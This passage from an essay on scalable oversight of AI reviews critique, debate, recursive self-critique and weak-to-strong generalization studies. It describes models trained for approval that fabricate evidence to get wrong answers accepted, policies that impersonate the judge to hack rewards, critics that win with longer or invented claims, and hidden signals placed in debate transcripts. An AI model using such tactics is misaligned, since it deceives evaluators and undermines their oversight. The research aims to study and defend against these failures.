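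Splitting the objection into 500 simple steps gives the layperson more to read about one bridge. A concept shortens the argument about every later bridge too. If a course takes $h$ hours and each check afterwards takes $k$ hours, the cost of confirming $n$ critiques is

$$\frac{h}{n} + k$$

hours each. With a 200-hour course and half-hour checks, a single critique costs 200.5 hours, but a thousand cost 42 minutes each. Flaws that are too expensive to confirm one at a time could become affordable, provided the same concept keeps coming up.

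### Four steps that can fail

For a lesson to bring a flaw within reach, four things have to go right:

1. The critic can convey the concept, in words or in some other way.
2. The evaluator has the necessary background, or can acquire it in the time available.
3. The evaluator really learns the concept.
4. What the critic teaches is true.

A critic that detects a flaw but can't express it fails at the first step. The *abc* dispute shows how demanding the second step can be, since even number theorists have to learn a whole theory before they can judge one inequality. If each of the four steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the explanation would succeed only 41% of the time.

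Evaluators usually notice when the first or second step fails, because they still don't understand the critique. They may not notice when the third or fourth fails, because they can finish a lesson feeling well informed after learning nothing useful or something false. A false lesson can do more damage than a false critique, because the evaluator may apply it to every output they judge afterwards.

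### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

The clearest evidence that people can learn new concepts from a superhuman system comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

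AlphaZero cannot describe its ideas, so the researchers looked for them in its neural network, which turns each position into a long list of numbers $z$. They searched for a set of weights $v$ that scored the line of play AlphaZero chose above a worse line it had considered:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \;\text{ for every move } t.$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ represent the positions after $t$ moves of the chosen line and the worse line. Keeping the total size of the weights, $\|v\|_1$, small favours simple concepts. The researchers then found other positions that fitted the same weights and used them as puzzles.

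The grandmasters saw only concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest, because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games. Many of the rejected candidates may have been familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, so these figures don't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is impossible to teach.

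Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts without help. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last phases. They never named or described the concepts, so the grandmasters had only the worked examples to learn from.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
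|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and calls it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time, so the evidence is encouraging but not strong.

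In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen, the strongest piece, for a bishop and a knight. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would lose. After seeing the idea, the grandmaster called it "clever". The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept, but then solved two of four new ones.

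Other attempts went worse. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a concept about giving up a pawn to gain space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson, but rejected its move in a related puzzle afterwards. In their comments on the final puzzles, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one. The researchers suggest that players may have fallen back on familiar strategies. An evaluator could similarly understand a critique, consider it seriously and still reject it.

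The study has no control group of grandmasters who took the final test without the lesson, so the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that top players already search for such moves routinely. They included a control when they taught the weaker versions of AlphaZero, which learned more from examples of a concept than from randomly chosen positions. Running the same comparison with grandmasters would help settle the question.

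The test was harder than an evaluator's job in one respect, because the players had to find the right move themselves, whereas an evaluator only has to confirm a flaw the critic has named. But the players were also exceptionally well prepared, being in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Their success doesn't show that the same examples would help a club player or a beginner.

We can learn little from the results about whether the teacher was truthful. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so a player who learned one of AlphaZero's mistakes would have scored higher for it. This is a small worry in chess, where AlphaZero has proved its strength by winning games, but it would be a large one in a field where nobody can check the teacher's ability by its results.

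### Explanations from a model rewarded for approval

Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which models became better at getting wrong answers past people, also shows how training can affect explanations. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Training rewarded arguments that people would probably accept. The table gives results for two versions of the reading task and one version of the programming task.

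| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after training | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences between chatbot answers | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first version of the task, people who read the trained model's arguments reached the wrong verdict more than 50% of the time, which is worse than choosing between the two answers at random.

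Reduced effort does not explain why evaluators made more errors after the model was trained. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and ran slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after training, so the result was not produced by a few gullible people.

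Wen and colleagues found that, before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its fabricated evidence was more believable. One argument included made-up quotations full of statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. A reader who takes consistency and detail as signs of a good explanation would have trusted the model more as it became more misleading.

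The researchers also trained models by rewarding correct answers. These models were right more often, and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The reward for approval therefore seems to be the main problem, though rewarding correctness requires knowing the right answer.

Explanations can mislead even without such training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a 2024 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues in which explanations from language models made people faster, but people also accepted convincing explanations that were wrong.

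### Persuasion that feels like learning

Persuasion research gives another reason to doubt an evaluator's own sense of having learned something. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI systems and skilled human persuaders, including elite debaters and professional canvassers, could persuade online participants. The participants discussed a British policy question by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated their agreement before and after.

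The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did on a 100-point scale. Their advantage disappeared when the researchers limited them to messages of human length, sent at human speed. The limit reduced checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points.

Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The researchers did not assign true and false claims at random, but these correlations are still a good reason not to rely only on asking evaluators whether a lesson worked.

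The setting differs from oversight in ways that probably favoured the persuaders. Nobody asked the participants to check facts or paid them for getting an answer right, and policy questions have no answer key. An evaluator who can pause, look things up and test a claim should be harder to mislead. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect of AI conversations shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but this fading would not protect an evaluator who gives a verdict the same day.

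Short critiques may help, since they leave more time to examine each claim. But limiting the AI's messages only made it about as persuasive as the best debaters, without making its claims true.

### How much evidence a successful check provides

An evaluator can guard against a persuasive teacher by accepting claims only on the strength of checks they carry out themselves. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out how many checks this takes when people make mistakes. Let $q$ be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, and $c$ the lowest chance that the person executes it correctly. In the worst case, every botched check passes. A false claim then passes with probability at most

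$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

The evaluator starts with an evidence value of 1 and divides it by $\bar q$ after each passed check. It rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once the value reaches $1/\delta$. The chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most $\delta$, whatever answers the model gives. If the claim is true and the model always gives adequate answers, the chance of accepting it after $n$ checks is at least $c^n$.

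In the paper's main example, an organiser checks a conference schedule for conflicts by testing randomly chosen requirements, such as that a speaker's two sessions do not overlap. If one of 20 requirements fails, a single random check misses it 95% of the time. The table applies the formulas with $\delta = 0.05$ and adds a much stronger check for comparison.

| | $q$ | $c$ | Checks needed | Chance of accepting a true claim |
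|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak check, very careful person | 0.95 | 0.999 | 59 | At least 94% |
| Weak check, less careful person | 0.95 | 0.9 | 66 | At least 0.1% |
| Strong check, less careful person | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2 | At least 81% |

With weak checks, an evaluator who errs one time in ten is almost never guaranteed to accept a true claim, because there are 66 chances to reject it by mistake. With a check that catches 90% of false claims, the same person needs only two rounds. In this framework, teaching is valuable if it makes strong checks possible or helps people carry them out reliably, but the explanation itself adds no evidence.

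The model may also steer the evaluator toward harmless questions. The paper proposes mixing questions that follow the conversation with randomly chosen ones. If the evaluator makes a random check with probability $\lambda$, and a random check catches a false claim with probability $\rho$, then $q = 1 - \lambda\rho$ even if the other questions are useless. In the schedule example, making half the checks random gives $q = 0.975$, so an evaluator who makes no mistakes needs about twice as many checks.

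The theorem treats the evaluator's knowledge as fixed, so it does not cover a critic that teaches the evaluator during the review. It also requires $c$ to hold whatever the model has said. A misleading lesson could break that requirement by teaching people to misapply a check to exactly the claims that should fail it, so somebody would have to measure $c$ after the lesson. The paper takes $q$ and $c$ as given, and its simulations use a second language model in place of the person, so it does not estimate how reliable real people would be.

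### True evidence that points somewhere else

A lesson can be one-sided even if every statement in it is true. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater might prove that it is while choosing evidence that subtly suggests neglected maintenance as the cause. The judge would reach the correct verdict, but might also form a view about maintenance that nobody examined.

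Correct answers can carry extra information. Suppose a list has two halves, and a model may return any marked entry. Under one hypothesis, three-quarters of the marked entries are in the first half, and under the other, three-quarters are in the second. If the model picks a marked entry at random, its answer is always correct, but the half containing that entry is a clue to which hypothesis is true. A model that chooses the entry deliberately can send a stronger signal. Similarly, a critic with twenty real flaws to choose from could report only those that make one design look bad.

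The paper's main results concern a form of debate in which one model reports a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any that seem wrong. The first model can shift each report by a small amount $\Delta$ in a direction that depends on a hidden fact. If the shifts are small enough, the debate reaches the correct verdict almost as often as before. Over $T$ rounds, the information about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to

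$$\Delta^2 T$$

until it reaches a fixed share of everything there was to learn. Halving the shift means that the same disclosure takes four times as many rounds.

Holland and colleagues propose letting the second model also challenge the average error over the last $W$ rounds, which exposes shifts too small to prove in any single round. Quadrupling $W$ halves the smallest shift the rule is guaranteed to catch, but the judge has to check more rounds. The remedy works against a steady shift in one direction, and they do not claim that it stops every hidden message.

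The proofs are about what information the transcript contains. They don't show that a person would notice the hidden message or change their mind because of it, so the idea of steering a judge's interpretation motivated the work but isn't something it proves. Even so, a requirement that the teacher be truthful has to cover which examples the teacher chooses, as well as whether each one is accurate. An engineer who has studied only bridges that failed through neglect may look for neglect in the next bridge and miss a faulty design.

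### Testing the evaluator without the teacher

Teaching and persuasion should have different effects on an evaluator's later work. We can test for this by having the evaluator judge new cases without the teacher and comparing the judgments with established answers. Half of the cases should contain real flaws that the evaluator needs the new concept to recognize, and half should be sound outputs with plausible but invented critiques. Suppose there are 100 of each, and evaluators cannot tell them apart before the lesson.

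| | Real flaws accepted | Invented flaws accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 50 | 50 |
| After a lesson that only persuades | 80 | 80 |
| After a lesson that teaches | 80 | 20 |

Invented flaws show whether evaluators have learned to tell real flaws from false ones or have only become more willing to agree with critiques. If the test had only real flaws, both kinds of evaluator would get the same score.

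A second, randomly chosen group of evaluators should receive an equally long lesson on something else and take the same test. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of the concept from the effect of practice, or of being told to expect surprises. The correct answers must come from a source other than the critic, such as experts, experiments or later events. Someone other than the critic should also choose the cases, and include some in which a crude version of the lesson gives the wrong answer. For example, an evaluator who has learned only that thin bridge decks are dangerous would misjudge a thin deck that is safe.

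The AlphaZero study comes close to this design, since the players faced new puzzles without AlphaZero's help, but it lacked a control group and an independent answer key. A similar experiment with critiques could use the expert-labelled errors that Recchia and colleagues collected in medicine and science. Evaluators without the relevant training could study explanations of some errors and then judge new cases without help.

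### What a good score leaves open

Suppose evaluators judge 100 fresh cases and get them all right. If their true error rate on such cases were above 3%, they would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. The score is therefore strong evidence that they are accurate on cases drawn in the same way. The disputed case is usually different, because test cases need a reliable way to settle the answer and the disputed case usually lacks one.

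Two rules can give the same answers on every test case and different answers on the one that matters. Suppose a critic teaches evaluators that drugs which alter a certain protein damage the liver, and they use this rule to correctly identify every drug known to cause liver damage within five years. Their perfect score doesn't show whether the rule is right about Leike's hypothetical drug, which would take thirty years to cause damage.

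Leike's worry about models that behave well only where people can check applies to lessons too. A critic could teach honestly where people can test the lesson and mislead them elsewhere. This could happen even if the critic has no motive to mislead, because rewarding it for evaluators' scores on cases with known answers doesn't penalize a lesson that leads them to wrong judgments on other cases.

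Some disputed cases are closer to the tested ones. For the slow-acting drug, researchers could test the concept on medicines that patients began taking decades ago. The critic would teach the concept using half of them, and evaluators would then predict the long-term harms of the other half from early data alone. Accurate predictions would be evidence that the concept works over thirty years, especially if the critic had never seen the records of the second half. They would justify more confidence about a new drug that acts like the old ones than about one whose mechanism none of them shared.

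## Critiques of critiques and debate

When an evaluator can't confirm a critique, a second model can attack it and the critic can answer the attack. The evaluator then only has to judge the last exchange, which may concern something much simpler than the original flaw. Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by repeating this step, with models pointing out flaws in a critique that is too hard to judge, then flaws in those objections, and so on.

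"AI safety via debate" uses a choice of holiday to illustrate when a debate should end. One model recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A traveller who decided before the last statement might have felt confident but would have missed something important. The debate should therefore end only when a model gives up because it doesn't expect another statement to change the traveller's mind.

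### A flaw that comes down to one measurement

Suppose the policy designs a footbridge, and the evaluator is not an engineer. The critic objects that a crowd could set the deck swinging dangerously, because the deck naturally swings from side to side about once a second and walkers push sideways at about the same rate. The evaluator has an hour and no way to confirm this.

A second model attacks the critique, accepting that a matching rate would be dangerous but saying the deck swings 2.25 times a second, which is too fast to match. The critic answers that this figure assumes a span of 60 metres, while the drawings show 90. The rate falls with the square of the span, so a deck one and a half times as long swings 2.25 times more slowly, or once a second. The second model accepts the calculation but insists that the span is 60 metres. The evaluator checks the drawings and finds that it is 90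 metres.

The evaluator still can't work out how a bridge moves. They accept the rest of the critique because the second model had a strong incentive to attack it and disputed only the span. If the drawings had shown 60 metres, the same check would have shown that the critique was wrong, so the evaluator now has a way to tell a real flaw from an invented one. But this depends on the second model finding the critique's mistakes. If the design includes dampers that would stop the swinging and the second model didn't mention them, the evaluator will reject a safe bridge.

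To state exactly when a critique succeeds, let $R_0$ be the set of true claims that the evaluator can confirm directly. A true claim is in $R_{n+1}$ if, whatever objection the other model raises, the critic has an answer in $R_n$ that defeats it. The length of the span is in $R_0$. The critique is in $R_1$ only if the critic can also answer every other objection with something the evaluator can confirm. For example, if the other model disputes the rule about spans, the critic can suggest twanging a ruler over the edge of a table at two different lengths. The other model chooses what to dispute, so a single objection with no confirmable answer is enough to protect a bad design.

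### Chains with no confirmable end

The chain of critiques is different for Leike's hypothetical drug, which causes harm after thirty years. The critic says the drug slowly alters a protein in the liver. The second model replies that the liver replaces the altered protein before it builds up. The critic answers that replacement slows down after twenty years on the drug. Each statement is simpler than a full account of the drug, but nobody has measured what it describes, and the evaluator can judge the last statement no better than the first.

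More rounds would not help. If no answer the critic can give is in $R_0$, then $R_1$ contains nothing new. Each later level is built from the previous one in the same way, so it contains nothing new either.

The *abc* dispute is a real example of a chain of critiques. Mochizuki answered his critics, and Joshi later disputed both sides, but a mathematician still needed to understand Mochizuki's theory to judge any of the replies.

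Irving and colleagues suggest detecting such failures by asking for the person's opinion after each statement. If it keeps shifting towards whoever spoke last, the debate isn't converging. They also want judges to reward a model that admits ignorance and shows that the ignorance is justified. In the drug debate, admitting ignorance would be honest and better than a confident mistake, but it would leave a true critique unconfirmed.

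### People judging critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the hypotheses that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original work and that this holds again at each further level. They compared critiquing critiques to the way managers evaluate their subordinates' assessments without going through all the details.

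In the first experiment, 32 graduates worked on multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, with up to 20 minutes for each. Some people answered a question and explained their reasoning. A critic read two such answers, discussed them and gave their own answer. A second-level critic read the same two answers and two critiques of them, and also gave an answer. A "critique" here is a reasoned choice between other people's work, and it does not necessarily identify a flaw.

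A second-level critique draws on the work of five people, so comparing it with one person's answer is unfair. For a fairer comparison, Wen, Lou and colleagues also took majority votes among five answers, and among three critiques of the same two answers. Each vote takes about as much effort as a second-level critique.

| Percentage correct | One answer | One critique | One second-level critique | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques |
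|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |

On average, a second-level critique is 16 points more accurate than a single answer. Its advantage is 4.5 points over a vote among five answers and 1.6 points over a vote among three critiques. Each task had 64 questions, so 1.6 points is about five questions out of 320, which could easily be chance. The researchers tried a third level on English and mathematics, where it beat the best vote of equal effort by 3.9 and 2.6 points, a difference of two or three questions on each task.

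People were more confident at higher levels of critique and usually worked faster. On Chinese reading, the average time fell from 17.8 minutes for an answer to 10.3 for a second-level critique, although on mathematics it rose slightly. These results fit the idea that the last judge's job gets easier. The evidence that the chain of critiques makes better use of the same total effort is much weaker.

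In the second experiment, people judged the work of two AI models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B, on harder mathematics and English questions. The models wrote the material at every level below the person's.

| Percentage correct | Person alone | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
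| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers at all. In 10 of the 12 comparisons, people were more accurate than the AI work they were judging, by up to 8.6 points. This is encouraging because the models were better than these people at answering unaided. But there was no majority vote for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from human judgement rather than from having several attempts to choose from. Accuracy fell at the last level in three of the four settings. The percentages fit tests of 64 questions, so each fall may be only one to three questions, but the results don't suggest that another level helps.

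When AI models did all the work, higher levels of critique mostly failed to improve on the original answers. This may be because the models seldom corrected errors from the level below. When both of the texts it had to compare were wrong, Gemma2 9B reached the right answer 13.6% of the time as a critic, 4.8% at the second level and 2.7% at the third. Qwen2.5 14B did so less than 2% of the time at every level. A flaw missed early would therefore probably stay missed.

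The study also provides little evidence about flaws outside $V$, the set an evaluator can confirm. Judges saw the original question and all the earlier work, and people like them can sometimes solve these questions alone. The study tests how well people combine several opinions, and it includes no flaw that the judges could not have confirmed.

### Weak judges on code and puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* studied judges that are weaker than the models they assess. The proposing model answered a problem and argued for its answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the judge, also a language model, decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the proposer argued without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one.

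The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by macro-F1, which gives the two kinds of answer equal weight. It also shows how often, in a sample of transcripts, the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
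|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Grids | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last two differences could be due to chance. In both pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Because they had only five pairs, the researchers present it as a hypothesis that debate helps when the critic knows more than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims.

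Some of the gain depends on how badly the judge does alone. The first pair's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 with a simpler prompt for the judge, and to 3.3 with the original prompt but a judge as large as the critic. In both cases, the gain shrank because the judge did better without a critic, while debate scores hardly changed.

The critic's opening statement accounted for all the benefit. On the three pairs where debate helped, removing the later rebuttals left 94–99% of the verdicts unchanged. This makes sense because the judge could immediately check the critic's objections, such as an input that breaks the program or a grid that a proposed rule doesn't fit. These flaws were already in $V$, so a second round had little to add.

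The critic also didn't have to find fault. In a forum discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the experiments, a reader said the set-up sounded like a "scaffolded grader", and the respondent conceded that this form of debate isn't adversarial. A critic that is free to agree can also let an error through. In a pilot run on a mathematics problem about sharing candy, the proposer answered 300, which differed from the official answer. The critic checked the arithmetic and agreed, without questioning how the proposer had interpreted the problem.

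### A critic that won by writing more

Rewarding the critic for winning makes debate adversarial, but it also gives the critic an incentive to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model in place of the human evaluator.) The same model wrote the solutions and the critiques, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each final answer was correct. The solution's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critique's reward was the remaining share.

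Without a critic, the policy soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before, and the policy kept most of what it had learned.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
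|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and training on correct answers. The two-point gain is modest, and Kenton and colleagues care more about accuracy staying near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so can't know when to stop training.

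The critic needed a word limit for this to work. In early runs without one, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words, and think that a critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it. They acknowledge that the cap also stops a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. This limits explanatory critiques, since few can teach an evaluator a new concept in 150 words.

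Even with the limit, the critic learned some undesirable behavior. By the end of training it rarely labeled a solution correct, though it had often done so early on and its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. It identified steps that the policy had skipped, but it also raised minor objections to the wording of problems.

A further round, in which the policy answers the critique, helped most clearly when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. The critic then began to invent quotations from the solution or falsely claim that the policy had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the policy answer made the judge's verdicts more reliable, and the policy became almost as accurate as one trained with the ordinary judge and a single critique. The rebuttals contained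 capital letters and accusations against the critic, but the judge gave more weight to the mathematics. Invented quotations are also easy to rebut, because anyone can check the solution and see that they aren't there. Preliminary runs with the ordinary judge found no advantage in the extra round.

In a test that bears more directly on the ceiling, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the correct answers, rewarding it either for classifying solutions correctly or for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic learned to classify solutions well but improved only slowly at convincing the judge. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy. The critic may also have been unable to express what it had detected, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

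Other results on training critics to win are mixed. Kenton and colleagues describe work by Wells and others in which the policy's accuracy rose but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious critiques. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) imitated training by generating many arguments and keeping the ones most likely to win. Kenton and colleagues summarise its results as showing that adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic to win added little.

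Kenton and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to people judging superhuman systems. Their judge and policy had similar designs and training data, and a person judging a far more capable AI might fail in quite different ways. They suggest that the comparison may be closer if developers use each generation of models to judge the next. Mathematics also has definite answers, and on subjective questions a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

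The judge was also not much weaker than the trained policy. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, compared with about three-quarters for the policy. It had to judge the final answer rather than the reasoning, so even after spotting a bad step, it might have to solve the problem to know whether the answer was wrong. This was harder than confirming a single flaw, which is the task debate is supposed to leave for the judge.

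### Long arguments and missing concepts

Debate can sometimes get round unfamiliar ideas without teaching them. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never studied. One model says that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729, and the other defends the lemma. They might eventually agree on these three statements:

1. Any free functor from sets to groups is a left adjoint of some forgetful functor.
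2. There is only one forgetful functor.
3. No functor has more than one left adjoint.

If the first model still denies that there is only one free functor, the judge can rule against it without knowing what a functor is, because the conclusion follows from the form of the three statements. The model can't switch to a different mistake because it has already named this one as the first. But the judge has confirmed only that the conclusion follows, and can trust the statements themselves only if the models had the knowledge and incentive to dispute any false ones.

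This works for concepts that people can handle by fixed rules, which is why much of mathematics is promising for debate. Irving and colleagues point out that people routinely reason with complex concepts in ways nobody can formalise, and that questions that depend on such reasoning are much harder to debate. A judge might also need an unfamiliar method of reasoning, such as a way to weigh many pieces of uncertain evidence, and a debater would first have to convince the judge that the method is sound.

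In the experiment in "AI safety via debate", the debaters gave the judge evidence it lacked. Two programs argued about which digit an image showed, and the judge saw only six of the image's pixels. With random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time. Part of that increase came from having to choose between two digits instead of ten. With all ten still possible, the judge was right 74.4% of the time. The debaters didn't have to teach the judge a new concept, because in every version it had already learned to recognise digits from a few pixels.

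Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles alone, yet a critic made it much better at judging a stronger model's answers. A judge can evidently use objections to work it couldn't produce itself. But Gemini already understood grids, colours and rules, and could check a proposed rule against the examples one grid at a time.

Recursion therefore has good theoretical support, and some experimental support, where a flaw takes a long time to check and the models can divide the dispute until one piece is easy. The models must also be able to tell which piece is wrong, and obfuscated arguments prevent this. None of these experiments shows that recursion helps where every piece requires a concept the evaluator lacks. Irving and colleagues proposed studying this with human debaters who have expertise the judge lacks. Researchers could record the last point in dispute in each debate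 and ask independent experts whether understanding it required specialist knowledge. If judges did well only when that point needed no such knowledge, as with the length of a span, the extra rounds would be saving them time without extending what they can understand.

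## Ways to use critiques that nobody can confirm one by one

Some true critiques will remain unconfirmed after every lesson and rebuttal that an evaluator has time for. To act on them, a developer has to rely on something other than checking each one, such as the critic's record on easier flaws, a policy trained to write only work that people can check, a rule that rejects any output with an unresolved objection, or a reading of the model's internal states. If a claim can be written in a formal language, a proof checker such as Lean can replace human confirmation, so these proposals matter most for claims that nobody can formalise.

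### Trusting a critic's record on easier flaws

A developer can train a critic on outputs whose flaws people can confirm, then rely on its critiques of outputs whose flaws they cannot confirm. This takes no evaluator time beyond what the training data requires. It works if the critic learns to recognise flaws in general, not just the kinds people can confirm.

Unfortunately, the same training data also fits a different lesson. For an output $x$, let $F(x)$ be 1 if the output is flawed and 0 if it isn't. Let $H(x)$ be 1 if the evaluator would accept that it is flawed, and 0 otherwise. If evaluators make no mistakes on the training data, then

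$$F(x) = H(x)$$

for every output in it, because the developer chose outputs whose flaws people can confirm. A critic that computes $H$ gets exactly the same reward as one that computes $F$. They give different answers about Leike's slow-acting drug, where $F$ is 1 and $H$ is 0. One critic reports the harm and the other calls the drug safe.

Evaluators do make mistakes, so $H$ fits the training labels better than $F$ does. If they mislabel 2% of 10,000 training outputs, a critic that computes $H$ matches all 10,000 labels, while one that computes $F$ matches 9,800. Careful relabelling can make $F$ fit as well as $H$, but not better.

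Which lesson a model learns then depends on which is easier for it to represent. A model trained on a lot of code may already have a good concept of a bug, and human oversights may be hard for it to predict. But it has also been trained on a lot of text about what people believe, which may make those oversights easier to predict.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this question with a small model in place of the human. The small model labelled examples, and a much larger model trained on those labels. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*,

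$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}},$$

where the ceiling is the accuracy the large model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training on weak labels | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
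| 22 language benchmarks | Often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confident answers, even when they contradict the labels |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the models were closer in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Further training without labels |

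The reward for confidence raised the typical recovery on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student, but no method worked in every setting. Results were worst for predicting people's preferences, the task closest to training on evaluators' judgements.

The students did learn some of their supervisors' errors. When student and supervisor differed greatly in size, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have helped, but finding the peak required the correct labels. Encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did.

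Burns and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to people. A large model may have no concept of a small model's errors, but future models will probably represent human behaviour very well, which would make human errors easier to imitate. Their large models' pre-training data also included human-level answers to similar tasks, so that knowledge may have been easier to draw out than superhuman knowledge would be.

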